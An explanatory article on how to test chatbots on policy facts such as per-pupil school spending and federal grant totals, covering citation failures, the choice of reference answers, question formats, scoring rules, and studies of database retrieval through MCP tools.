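# Testing chatbots on policy facts by checking the sources they cite

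## What is tested, and how a chatbot comes to cite a source

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answer questions about public spending, taxes and rules, and list sources on request. Each runs on a large language model, a program that is trained on a vast body of text and writes its replies a few characters at a time. Researchers test these systems with *policy questions*, questions about public affairs whose answers anyone can check against a record. The tester compares the chatbot's answer with the record, then opens every source the chatbot cited. Checking the sources is necessary because a chatbot can give a correct figure but cite a page that is unrelated to it or never existed.

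In the audit behind Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance*, the research institute Just Facts asked four chatbots whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other country. It does not. For 2020, a table from the US government's National Center for Education Statistics, NCES (2023), lists $24,864 per pupil for Luxembourg, $16,484 for Norway, $16,004 for Austria, $15,262 for Iceland and $15,186 for the United States. The figures are adjusted for purchasing power, so a dollar buys roughly the same goods in each country. The table covers only members of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, but one country ahead of the United States is enough to make the answer no. The exact US rank is less secure, because Iceland is only $76 ahead and South Korea, in sixth place, is only $38 behind.

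### Four checks on one reply

Suppose a chatbot replies that the United States ranked fifth in 2020 and links to a page on the NCES website. A tester can check whether the answer is correct, whether the page exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is a suitable source. A reply can pass any of these checks and fail the next.

Testers check each answer against a *reference answer*, which is the answer they treat as correct, together with the official record it comes from. *Answer accuracy* is the share of questions that the chatbot answers in agreement with the reference answer. Either a person or an *LLM judge* (a language model that grades another model's answers or citations) can make the comparison. A reply that says only that the chatbot could not find an answer is an *abstention*, and testers must decide in advance how to score it.

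A *citation* is a web address or bibliographic reference that a model gives in support of a claim. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, provide terms for citations that fail. A *non-resolving URL* is a cited address that returns an error or does not connect. It is a *stale URL* if a web archive holds an earlier copy of the page, which shows that the page existed and has since moved or disappeared. It is a *fabricated URL* (Rao and colleagues write "hallucinated") if there is no sign that the page ever existed. A *fabricated reference* is a bibliographic entry for a report, paper or court case that does not exist.

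A cited source can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for. A source *supports* a claim when a reader of that source alone would accept the claim as stated. Citing a real source for a claim it does not support is *misattribution*. For example, a country note from the OECD (2025) puts US spending at $20,387 per student, but this official figure covers primary school through university and includes research. *U.S. education system doesn’t rank worst in the world* (McCullough, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, places the United States third on that broad measure and sixth for primary school alone. A chatbot that cited the article for "third in spending per school pupil" would be making a false claim, even though the link works and the publisher is reputable. Testers often want one number for both existence and support. The *source validity rate* is the share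 of cited sources that exist and support the answer given.

Fitness is the hardest of the four to establish. NCES's *Education Expenditures by Country* (2023), a web page last updated in August 2023, ranks the United States fifth for 2019. The page exists, is official, and supports that claim. But an NCES table from October 2023 contains revised data that also puts Iceland ahead for 2019, making the United States sixth. The OECD has since published newer editions of the underlying report, up to *Education at a Glance 2026* (2026). A copy of the data may also be unfit to cite. In BMFTR's *Expenditure by educational institutions per pupil/student in equivalent US dollars*, a German government table of OECD data, every figure in the row for US spending in 2022 matches the 2021 row to the dollar. Anyone who cites that row for a 2022 total is probably citing an older figure mislabeled as 2022.

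### Where the figure comes from

A model can recall a spending figure from its training, search the web for it or query a database. The method matters to a tester because the citation comes from a different place in each case.

Recall means that the model produces the figure from its parameters, the numbers that training sets. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early way to test recall, in which researchers gave a model an incomplete sentence, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked how highly it ranked the right word. A model recalls a figure for school spending the same way, as a likely continuation of the text. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) contrasts knowledge learned in a model's parameters with knowledge that a system retrieves from outside.

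Ordinary training does not label each fact with the document it came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), researchers inserted document identifiers into the training text and then trained the model a second time to cite them. Without similar training, a model that works from recall has no record to consult when a user asks for a source, so it generates the address piece by piece from learned patterns, as it does all its text.

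Many official web addresses follow a pattern that makes them easy to guess. NCES publishes its spending table every year under the number 605.10. The address of the 2023 edition is the same as that of NCES's *Gross domestic product per capita and expenditures on education institutions* (2021), except that "23" replaces "21". A model that has learned the pattern can write the address for any other year without having seen the page. Some of these guesses will be correct, and the tester will then find a working link to a page that the model did not use for its answer.

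OECD addresses are harder to guess. They consist of a readable title followed by an eight-character code, such as "178e2c40" for the OECD page on indicators of education finance and "87702728" for the page on how countries pay for primary and lower secondary school. The code can't be worked out from the title. If each character is one of sixteen, as these examples suggest, there are about 4.3 billion possible codes, so a model that composes an address from patterns will get the title right but the code wrong. The reason models write an address in such cases, instead of leaving it out, lies in how developers train and reward them.

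A *search-augmented model* runs a web search and writes its answer from the results. Google's developer documentation describes the steps. The model first assesses whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes one or more queries, runs them, and writes a reply from the results. The reply comes with annotations that each link a stretch of text, identified by its start and end positions, to a web address. In Google's example about the 2024 European football championship, the sentence naming the winner is linked to an Al Jazeera address, and the sentence about Spain's record number of titles is linked to one from UEFA, European football's governing body.

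An address that comes out of a search index belongs to a page that somebody once published, which removes most of the guesswork. Several gaps remain:

- The search may not happen. In the main programming interface that OpenAI offers, a model with web search switched on may still answer without using it.
- A list of sources can be a list of pages that merely turned up. OpenAI keeps the full set of pages consulted apart from the usually shorter set of citations. In xAI's system, when a developer turns inline citations off, the remaining annotations list the sources met during the search and no longer point to any passage of the answer.
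- A user who asks for a list of addresses, as Just Facts did, may get addresses that the model typed as ordinary text, and some of those can come from recall even when a search took place.

A *deep research agent* works the same way but runs many searches in sequence and writes a long report with citations. Rao and colleagues suspect that such systems sometimes combine the address patterns of several retrieved pages into a new address.

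To query a database, the model fills in a structured request, for instance country United States, level primary and secondary, year 2020, unit dollars per full-time pupil, and the database returns a number. The *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* is an open standard through which a model can call outside tools like this. The proper citation is a record of the query, which the software that ran the query can write itself, so the model has no chance to invent it. The source note on the NCES table comes close to this ideal. It names the OECD's Online Education Database, gives the address, and dates the retrieval to October 3, 2023. But the address leads to the database's front page, so a reader who wants to find $15,186 again has to know which filters to set. The typical error with database queries is a wrong filter. If the request for 2021 includes universities, for example, the database returns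 $20,387, which is a correct figure but not the one for primary and secondary education alone.

Someone who sees only the answer will find it hard to tell which route the chatbot took. A chatbot can recall a figure and then search for a page to cite for it, producing a sentence that looks exactly like one written from the page.

### Right answers with wrong sources

Because the figure and the citation can come from different places, either can be wrong while the other is right. Say a county's audited accounts show that it spent $42 million on road repair in 2024, and a chatbot has to state the sum and cite a source.

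| | Source exists and supports the answer given | Source does not exist, or does not support the answer given |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | "$42 million", with a link to the audited accounts, which list $42 million | "$42 million", with a link to a county web page that never existed |
| **Answer wrong** | "$47 million", with a link to a newspaper article that reports $47 million by mistake | "$24 million", with a link to the audited accounts, which list $42 million |

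The fabricated link can do harm even though the $42 million beside it is correct. Only the tester has the reference answer, so a reader with only the reply and a dead link can't tell the correct $42 million from the incorrect $24 million.

The newspaper error is worse in one respect, because a reader who follows the link will find the mistake confirmed. Good publishers make such errors too. FactCheck.org's *Trump Wrong About U.S. Rank in Education Spending and Outcomes* (2025) is sound on schools, but it reports that US spending per college student, $36,274, was the highest in the OECD in 2021. The German ministry's table shows $60,264 for Luxembourg in the same year. A chatbot that repeated the claim and cited FactCheck.org would be wrong, even though its source exists and supports its answer.

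The tester has to record, for each reply, both whether the answer is right and whether the source is valid, because separate totals don't show how often the two occur together. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions with one source each, gets 80 answers right, and cites 50 valid sources. Anywhere from 30 to 50 of its replies could have both a right answer and a valid source.

### Why the source matters more for policy facts

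Readers can catch many errors of general knowledge without looking anything up, because the errors conflict with other things they know. For example, most would object to a claim that the Second World War ended in 1965. Spending totals are harder to judge. Most people would reject $150 or $1.5 million per pupil, but hardly anyone has a sense of whether the United States spends $15,000 or $18,000, and a question about rank can depend on a much smaller difference. In 2021, according to the OECD figures that FactCheck.org used, Austria spent $15,415 per primary pupil and the United States $15,270. The gap is under one percent, so readers can't tell which country spent more by judging whether the figures seem plausible.

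People also repeat policy figures and use them to argue for decisions. Donald Trump has claimed since the 2016 campaign that the United States spends the most per pupil in the world. FactCheck.org asked for a source in 2016 and again in 2025 and received none. When PolitiFact asked, as McCullough reports, a White House spokesperson pointed to results from a national school assessment that contained no international comparison, a human example of misattribution. The claim later became an argument for closing the federal Department of Education, and according to AFP's *Has US Education Dept impeded students?* (2025), Trump signed an executive order to that end in March 2025. A legislative aide or reporter who asks a chatbot the same question is in the same position as those fact-checkers and can't verify the number without opening the record behind it.

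## Writing the questions and fixing the correct answers

Before testers can mark a chatbot wrong, they need a reference answer they can defend. Choosing one is hard for questions about public spending, because official records often contain several figures that fit the wording of the question.

### One question, many totals

In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues tested chatbots on US government records in July and August 2025. One of their questions was how much the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) awarded to non-profit organisations in Texas in fiscal year 2022. Their reference answer is $3.2 billion, from USAspending.gov, the government's public database of grants, contracts and loans. They do not say how they defined the total or when they looked it up, and both affect the number.

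The total depends on whether the tester counts promises or payments. *Federal Spending Guide* (2023), the database's manual, defines an *obligation* as a promise by the government to spend money and an *outlay* as the actual payment. Suppose HHS awards a Houston clinic a $3 million grant in September 2022, commits the whole sum at once and pays it over the following three years. The grant adds $3 million to obligations for fiscal year 2022 and nothing to that year's outlays. The word "awarded" suggests obligations, which are also the safer choice for earlier years because agencies did not have to report outlays for most awards until fiscal year 2022.

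"Funding" is vague too. It could mean only grants, or it could include the contracts under which agencies buy services from non-profits. It could also include loans, but the database counts only what the government expects a loan to cost it, which is usually far less than the sum it lends. "Non-profit" also needs a definition. The database has a separate category for private universities, so a search for non-profits may miss universities that are non-profit.

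A tester must also decide what counts as being "in Texas". The database records the recipient's legal business address and, separately, the *place of performance*, where most of the work happens. A Dallas charity that runs clinics in Oklahoma counts towards Texas by address but Oklahoma by place of performance. The Congressional Research Service guide *Tracking Federal Awards* (2026) recommends using place of performance to locate projects. But "non-profit organisations in Texas" describes organisations with a Texas address at least as well as it describes those working there.

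Much of the money reaches non-profits indirectly. For example, HHS gives a grant to the state of Texas, which passes part of it to a local charity as a *subaward*. A search limited to direct awards misses the charity. A search that includes subawards can return duplicates, because grant recipients have often reported the same subaward more than once, according to *About the Data* (2025), the database's notes on its own records. Payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, are also hard to trace, because HHS reports them as monthly lump sums to "multiple recipients" in the county of the contractor that handles the money. A search for non-profits will therefore not find what Medicare paid a non-profit hospital in Houston.

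This practice can produce a reference answer that matches the database but is misleading. Mendoza and colleagues also asked which congressional districts received the most money in fiscal year 2023. Their answer is Indiana's seventh, in Indianapolis, with $127.5 billion, or $170,118 per resident. The total is probably so high because a contractor there handles Medicare money for patients elsewhere, and because the state government, which is based there, receives grants.

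Fiscal year 2022 ran from October 1, 2021 to September 30, 2022, so it shares only nine months with calendar year 2022. The database also offers two ways to search, which can give different totals for the same dates. A search for awards returns every award active during the period, and the total for a grant that began in 2019 can include money from other years. A search for transactions returns only the sums that agencies committed between the two dates.

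The database also changes. Agencies have two weeks to report a new grant, and they can correct old records. Unless the tester notes the date of the search, nobody can later tell whether the chatbot made a mistake or the records changed.

If a question leaves open the kind of payment, type of award, location and year, and each has two options, it has sixteen possible totals. A question that specifies all four might read: "According to USAspending.gov on August 1, 2025, how much did HHS obligate in federal fiscal year 2022 in direct grants to non-profit organisations with a business address in Texas?" The tester should save the search settings and the downloaded result along with the answer.

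### Inflation, exchange rates and levels of government

Questions about change over time require further choices, such as which levels of government to count. In the audit that Issues & Insights published, Just Facts asked whether average government funding per US college student, adjusted for inflation, has increased or decreased since 2000. Its reference answer is that funding from all levels of government has increased by 31%. Just Facts says that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders found a decrease by counting only state and local money.

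Leaving out federal money can exclude about half of combined federal and state funding. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two Decades of Change in Federal and State Higher Education Funding* (2019), federal and state funding per student became roughly equal shortly after the 2007–09 recession.

State funding per student fell for long periods. *A Lost Decade in Higher Education Funding*, from the left-leaning think tank CBPP, puts it 16% lower in 2017 than in 2008, after inflation. But when the comparison ends in 2022, funding per student is 0.6% above the 2008 level, or 3.1% above it with federal pandemic relief included, according to figures from the association of state higher education officials reported by The Washington Times (2023).

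Total funding can rise while funding per student falls. Education Next (2022) reported that state and local spending on colleges grew by 13.5% after inflation between 1987 and 2015, while the number of students grew by 57.4%. Spending per student therefore fell by about 28%. The teachers' union NEA compared state funding in 2008 and 2020 and found an increase in 40 states before adjusting for inflation, in 24 after adjusting for it, and in 18 after also dividing by the number of students (counting states that held level).

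The choice of price index also matters. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that calls state "disinvestment" in colleges a myth, compared two indices on the same data. States provided $2,355 per student in 1980 and $11,683 in 2024. Adjusted for consumer prices, the 1980 figure is $7,447 in today's money, so funding rose by 57%. Adjusted for college costs, it is $10,296, so funding rose by only 13%. Cato regards the cost index as a mistake, partly because it ignores colleges' growing use of cheaper part-time lecturers. But the cost index is meant to measure how much teaching the money could pay for, whereas the consumer index measures what it would have bought taxpayers.

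"Increased" is a defensible answer to the question Just Facts asked, because "government funding" without qualification includes federal money. A chatbot that answered "decreased" might have correctly read a real table of state funding, but it could not show which measure it had used because it had only two options to choose from.

Comparing spending between countries requires converting it into one currency. Suppose a country spends 100,000 crowns per pupil. If a dollar trades for 10 crowns, that is $10,000 at the exchange rate. But if goods that cost $1 in the United States cost 12.5 crowns there, converting at *purchasing power parity* gives $8,000. Just Facts' question about whether the United States spends the most per school pupil does not specify the conversion, but the answer is no either way. Luxembourg spends 64% more after adjustment for purchasing power, and its prices are not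 low enough for the exchange rate to reverse the ranking. The safest questions have the same answer under every reasonable definition.

### Figures that change after publication

Statisticians revise some figures after publishing them. The US government releases a first estimate of economic growth soon after each quarter ends, then changes it as more data arrive. Both the first and revised figures are official.

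*Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), tested how well a model recalls such figures. They asked the June 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, without web search, for quarterly values going back to the 1940s of inflation-adjusted GDP growth, consumer price inflation, industrial production growth and the unemployment rate. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table lists the root mean square error in percentage points, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight.

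| Series | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| GDP growth | 3.54 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Industrial production growth | 7.59 | 3.74 | 2.60 |

The model recalled recent unemployment and inflation almost exactly. It followed the broad booms and recessions in GDP but missed many of the quarterly swings. Its errors were larger for earlier decades, perhaps partly because the economy was more volatile then, which makes the figures harder to recall to the decimal. For most series, the errors also roughly doubled in the year before the model's training data ended in April 2024, perhaps because people had not yet written much about those months.

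Crane and colleagues then checked which version of GDP growth the model remembered. They asked for the fully revised figure and looked for the weighted average of the two published versions that best predicted the model's answers for 1980 to 2019:

model's answer ≈ 0.41 × first figure + 0.59 × revised figure

If the first figure was 2% and the revised one 3%, the formula predicts an answer of about 2.6%, which matches neither. When they asked for the first figure instead, its weight rose only to 0.66, so the model still blended the two figures even when the question specified which one was wanted.

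Crane and colleagues already called the model somewhat outdated in slides from June 2025, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about current systems. Newer models could still blend different versions of a figure, because much of the text that models learn from does not make clear which version it uses.

The word "latest" causes similar trouble. Crane and colleagues told the model to imagine it was 5pm on a given day in 2014 or early 2015, and asked for the most recent month with available data. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one of 13 economic series named a month whose data had not yet been released. Mendoza and colleagues found a related problem with PLACES, a federal dataset of local health estimates. Its 2024 edition contains data from 2022, but chatbots that needed a figure for 2022 typically looked in the 2022 edition. A careful question therefore gives the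 period the data describe, and the reference answer names the edition.

### What each question format measures

The same fact can become several kinds of question:

| Format | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Did HHS award these non-profits about $1 billion, $3 billion or $9 billion? | Recognising the answer in a list |
| Open question | How much did HHS award them? | Producing the answer without help |
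| False premise | Why did HHS award them nothing in 2022? | Noticing a mistake and correcting it |
| Named dataset | According to USAspending.gov, how much did HHS award them? | Finding and reading a given source |

Multiple choice is easy to grade but gives credit for lucky guesses. If a chatbot knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among *n* options, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. A score of 80% then means it knew 60% of the answers if there were two options, and 75% if there were five.

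Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured the effect of removing the answer options. Between February 9 and 22, 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 five-option questions about each day's BBC News stories. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored between 90% and 96%, GPT-5 scored 85%, and GPT-4o mini scored 69%. On April 6, they asked one day's questions both with and without the options. Without them, scores fell by 11–13% for the best systems and by 16–17% on average.

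The wrong options also determine how hard a question is. Suzgun and colleagues included wrong options that were close to the correct value and others that gave the figure for a part instead of the whole. For a spending question, the most revealing wrong options are totals based on other definitions of spending, such as outlays when the question asks for obligations.

False premises lowered accuracy far more than open questions did. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered a fact in the question, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Noticing the mistake and finding the right answer were partly separate skills. The model that caught the most false premises (80%) came second in accuracy to one that caught 59%. Testers who use such questions should grade the two skills separately.

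When a question names the dataset, the chatbot doesn't have to choose a source. Mendoza and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the dataset's name, which helps show whether a chatbot chose a bad source or failed to read a good one. Ordinary users may not know that the dataset exists, so their questions may not name it.

Precise wording has the same drawback. Just Facts asked in what share of US households with children a child goes hungry on an average day because the family is poor. The answer is less than 1%. Someone who wants to know how many American children go hungry would probably not specify an average day or a cause, and a chatbot could reasonably reply with a broader measure that gives a much higher figure. Just Facts acknowledges that its exact wording may have guided the chatbots to the right answers, and that many of its questions were already online.

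Reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact write neutral questions that a reader might reasonably ask. Such questions are closer to real use than ones that specify a measure, but they are harder to grade. One solution is to ask both versions, and to accept any reasonable measure in reply to the natural one as long as the chatbot says which measure it used.

### Writing the scoring rule before the test

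A tester who sees the replies before setting the scoring rules will be tempted to fit the rules to them. The most basic rule is how close a number has to be to the reference answer. If that answer is $3.2 billion, the tester might accept anything that rounds to it, from $3.15 billion to just under $3.25 billion, or anything within 5%, from $3.04 billion to $3.36 billion. The wider range allows for more rounding, but it can also accept a figure for a different quantity. If the reference answer is for obligations and outlays were $3.1 billion, a chatbot that gave outlays by mistake would pass. Rankings need an exact match, while growth rates need a fixed margin in percentage points, because 5% of a rate near zero is almost nothing.

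Each question needs its own definition of partial credit. Mendoza and colleagues graded replies as correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer. One of their questions was how much the accounting firm Ernst & Young received from the HHS inspector general's office, and what share of the office's spending that was. A reply with the right sum but the wrong share is clearly half right. Some reference answers, though, are too vague to grade against. For the question of which states had the largest yearly increase in disaster spending, the reference answer is that there is no easy way to tell, followed by the name of the state with the highest total.

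Scoring wrong answers below abstentions can change which chatbot ranks higher. Suppose chatbot A gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, while chatbot B gets 55 right and 5 wrong and declines to answer 40. A has the higher accuracy, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, A scores 20 and B scores 50. In general, if a wrong answer loses *c* points and an abstention scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is zero with no penalty, 50% with a penalty of one point and 75% with a penalty of three. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately lets readers apply their own penalty.

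The instructions to the chatbot can also prevent it from declining to answer. Crane and colleagues at first received many ranges and non-answers, so they told the model always to give a single number. When asked for the first published growth figure for the last quarter of 1945, it reasoned to a range of −2% to −5% and then answered −3.5%. That instruction suits a study of memory, but in a test of reliability it would produce errors where the model would otherwise have expressed uncertainty.

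A *pre-analysis plan* records such decisions before the test begins. Just Facts drafted one, revised it after comments from three people with doctorates, finished it before opening any chatbot accounts, and has since published it. A useful plan contains the exact questions, the reference answers with their records and dates, the models, the number of times the tester will ask each question, and the scoring rules. It should also include a rule for handling reference answers that turn out to be wrong, since a tester may otherwise look for such errors only when the result is unwelcome. Trial runs should come before the plan and use questions that will not count toward the results.

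### How the choice of questions can tilt a result

A plan does not make the questions fair. The figures on college funding support two questions with clear answers:

- Has funding per student from all levels of government risen since 2000? (Yes, according to Just Facts.)
- Did state funding per student fall between 2008 and 2017? (Yes, according to CBPP.)

People who think government has abandoned colleges will get the first question wrong, and people who think states never cut their support will get the second wrong. A tester could make a chatbot look biased to the left or right by using many questions of one kind.

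Just Facts tried to avoid this by including questions that target false claims from both sides. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. If the questions about left-wing claims depend on obscure records and those about right-wing claims depend on well-known facts, even an unbiased chatbot will repeat more left-wing falsehoods. Testers can reduce this problem by having people with opposing views write and review the questions, or by drawing records at random from a database and writing a question about each.

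Questions can also favour a particular company. Suzgun and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to write their questions, and the same model then came first, less than one point ahead of Grok 4. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small gap. They also note that companies with better access to BBC pages had an advantage, because every question came from a BBC article.

The share of trick questions also affects the overall score. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of chatbots' answers about US elections, reports results on ordinary voters' questions separately from results on adversarial ones. A single average would depend mostly on how many of each the testers included.

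## Checking the answers against official records

Once the questions and reference answers are settled, a tester can ask chatbots the questions and compare their replies with the official records. Chatbots from mid-2025 could usually explain how an official database works but could rarely read a number from it. They did much better when software let them query the database directly, though the improvement was smaller than some published figures suggest.

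### Explaining a database and reading from it

Mendoza and colleagues were fellows of the US Digital Corps, a government programme for technologists early in their careers. They ran their trial in three rounds between July 24 and August 1, 2025, using two databases. USAspending.gov combines data from more than 400 government sources. PLACES, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is a simpler set of tables with health estimates for counties, towns and smaller areas. The team wrote 22 questions about spending and 18 about health, of three kinds:

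- *Retrieval* questions ask for a number, such as the percentage of adults with asthma in Miami-Dade County, Florida, in 2022.
- *Methodology* questions ask how the database works, such as how PLACES defines short sleep (less than seven hours a night on average).
- *Interpretation* questions require a comparison or a calculation, such as which of two agencies awarded more money to tribal governments.

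In the first round, the team asked the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4.1) and Gemini (2.5 Flash) each question ten times, using a new chat each time. Both chatbots did well on methodology questions. ChatGPT answered 93% of these correctly for PLACES and Gemini 88%, and both scored 100% for USAspending. They did badly on retrieval questions. For PLACES, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer in 73% of trials, usually because it confused the year of an edition with the year of its data, and Gemini declined to answer in 63%. For USAspending, the chatbots usually replied with instructions for looking up the number.

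This is probably because explanations of a database are ordinary text, which appears in training data and web searches, while the numbers are harder to reach. Many federal sites load their data with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, so a program that copies only the page's text misses the figures. Mendoza and colleagues suspect that this is one cause of the failures and that scattered documentation is another. They found a note about the two-year lag in PLACES data on a developer page outside the government's websites, and it mentioned only the 2023 edition.

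Mendoza and colleagues report that the models often cited PLACES for figures that did not come from it. Someone who clicked the link would find a real government website on the right subject and might check no further. Many users face this risk, since ChatGPT sent federal websites 12 million visits in August 2025.

Mendoza and colleagues give conflicting figures for retrieval accuracy. In their summary, they report 0% for USAspending and 2.1% for PLACES, but in the body of the report they give 5% for ChatGPT and 0% for Gemini. All of these figures are close to zero, so the finding that retrieval was poor holds for these two models, but the 2.1% figure is not reliable as a precise measurement.

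### The same problem with economic statistics

Economic growth rates are far better known than local health estimates, and chatbots have got those wrong too. In an experiment for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, in each year from 2018 to 2025. The prompt told it to take the data from the latest *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's regular volume of forecasts. They made the request 25 times, with the results quoted in Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the Dangers of Asking AI about Statistics* (2026):

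| Setting | Requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Each in a separate conversation | 10 | 17% |
| All in one conversation, with the *World Economic Outlook* loaded | 5 | 14% |

These percentages cannot be shares of whole tables, because ten tables can only give multiples of 10%. They must be shares of smaller parts, perhaps single growth rates, of which a complete table contains 56. Errors within a table tend to occur together, since a chatbot that uses the wrong edition can get dozens of figures wrong at once. It can also copy its previous table within a conversation. The 34% may therefore reflect one conversation that started well, and the gap between 17% and 14% is too small to show that loading the document did harm, although it clearly did not solve the problem.

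The wrong numbers are hard to spot. In May 2025, the slides *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) gave the example of a chatbot that put a government's debt at 117.1% of GDP. The IMF's published figures were 123.256% for gross debt and 97.594% for net debt, which subtracts some of the government's financial assets. The chatbot's number lies between the two.

A small British test found similar errors. In the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness tested about ten chatbots and search tools on June 4 and 5, 2025, by asking how much UK GDP changed in each quarter of 1973. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures are 4.9%, 0.2%, −0.9% and −0.4%. Gemini matched all four. Microsoft's Copilot got them wrong on the first attempt and right on the second. ChatGPT was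 within 0.1 percentage points for every quarter, then declined to answer when asked again. Perplexity gave a different answer each time.

Google's search summary gave growth as 9.6% in the first quarter and gave two figures for the fourth, 3.7% and 13.2%. The four official rates compound to 3.7% over the year, so the summary's 3.7% was probably growth since the same quarter of 1972. If so, the figure is correct but answers a different question. The reference answer also has a weakness. Nellis and Furness found two ONS pages with different figures for 1973, apparently because the ONS had revised the first two quarters. Some of the near misses may therefore be older official figures.

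### Better prompts and ready-made data

A chatbot may fail because it cannot find a number or cannot read it. In their second round, on July 28, Mendoza and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes. They asked GPT-4.1 six retrieval questions for each database, using seven prompts that gave progressively more help.

| What the prompt contained | Result |
|---|---|
| The question alone; with a request for sources; with a request to justify the sources as well | ChatGPT mostly failed, and often used other websites with outdated figures |
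| The question and the name of the database | No clear improvement |
| A request to write the database query | ChatGPT sometimes chose the right part of the database but rarely the right settings |
| The same request, with a link to the documentation | Queries for PLACES still failed; those for USAspending generally needed small corrections |
| The question and the database's response to the correct query | ChatGPT answered correctly |

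Asking ChatGPT for sources, or for reasons to trust them, did not get it to the right number. Mendoza and colleagues write that better prompts "boosted" its accuracy to 4.2%, below the 5% they report for the first round. One correct answer in 24 would give 4.2%, and there were six questions under each of the four prompts that asked for an answer. ChatGPT wrote a valid query only 17% of the time, which would be two queries in twelve. With so few cases, one lucky answer changes the percentage noticeably.

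Once the prompt contained the right data, accuracy rose to 100% ("nearly 100%" in the summary). Mendoza and colleagues conclude that the models are weak at retrieving data, not at interpreting it. That is a fair conclusion, but the task was easy because they had chosen the right record themselves, and ChatGPT only had to copy a value from a short, labelled list. In the IMF experiment, ChatGPT was given an entire publication and had to find the right tables and rows itself, and most of its figures were wrong. The two tests used different questions and perhaps different models, but together they suggest that a model needs to be given the relevant lines of a document, not just the whole document.

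### How a question becomes a database query

Software can fetch those few lines through an *application programming interface* (API), a channel through which one program requests data from another. Most people don't know how to write an API request, and GPT-4.1 usually got it wrong. An MCP server is a program that helps the model do so. It offers the model a set of *tools*, each of which performs one kind of request. Mendoza and colleagues describe the process with a question about visits to the dentist:

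1. A user asks what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018.
2. The model looks through the server's tools and finds one named "get_cdc_places_data", with a description that says it fetches data from PLACES.
3. The model checks which settings the tool requires and fills them in: the year 2018, the code for dental visits, and counties as the level of geography.
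4. The server turns these settings into a query and sends it to the database's API.
5. The database returns the data, and the server passes them to the model.
6. The model reads the figure and writes the reply.

The model can still query the database with the wrong setting. PLACES, for example, publishes both crude and age-adjusted rates. In Kauai County, Hawaii, 36.9% of adults slept too little in 2018 by the crude measure and 38.1% by the adjusted one. A tester should therefore check the query as well as the reply.

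The design of the server affects how often such mistakes happen. USAspending's API has more than a hundred *endpoints*, addresses that each handle one type of request. Mendoza and colleagues used only 12 of them, partly because a model with too many tools has trouble choosing. They later concluded that they should have grouped related requests into single tools, as the USAspending website does. The server must also filter large responses or send them in parts, because Claude Desktop, the application they used, appeared to accept no more than about one megabyte from a tool.

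StatGPT, the IMF's own system, applies the same idea to economic statistics. As Tebrake put it, the model's job is to "generate a query that can be executed against a structured dataset". The queries follow SDMX, a standard that statistical agencies have used since the early 2000s. For the G7 request, the model would specify the dataset, the seven countries, real GDP growth, annual data and the years 2018 to 2025. The database would then return all 56 figures, so the model would not need to estimate any of them.

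Tebrake and colleagues say that this method retrieves the exact published figures "every time". However, it can't guarantee that the model has requested the right series. Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable warn in Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* that when a dataset's descriptions are poor, a system may treat "inflation" as whichever price measure is easiest to find. Tebrake's slides list 20 possible sources and 11 possible measures, including several price indices, for a single request for "economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7.

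When the Market Research Society published its test in July 2025, Nellis and Furness had seen only demonstrations of StatGPT, which was not connected to the UK databases they wanted to use. They recommended connecting it and then testing it. People without such a system can narrow a request in stages, first to a subject, then to a dataset, and then to a figure within it. Tebrake and colleagues suggest this as a short-term remedy, according to Conversable Economist.

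### What the servers changed

In the third round, on August 1, 2025, Mendoza and colleagues tested MCP servers they had built for the two databases. They switched to Claude Sonnet 4, which they describe as the only model that supported MCP at the time, and asked each question with and without the server.

For PLACES, they wrote ten new questions. Without the server, Claude answered none of them and explained how to find the data. With it, Claude answered all ten correctly in every trial. (The text says that there were ten trials of each question, while the caption to the results says five.)

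The USAspending test reused the 22 earlier questions, but the tools covered only 19 of them. Without the server, Claude got 15 of the 22 wrong. With it, Claude answered 17 of the 19 covered questions correctly (89.5%) and one partly correctly. It got the other wrong because the part of the database that handles congressional districts was out of service.

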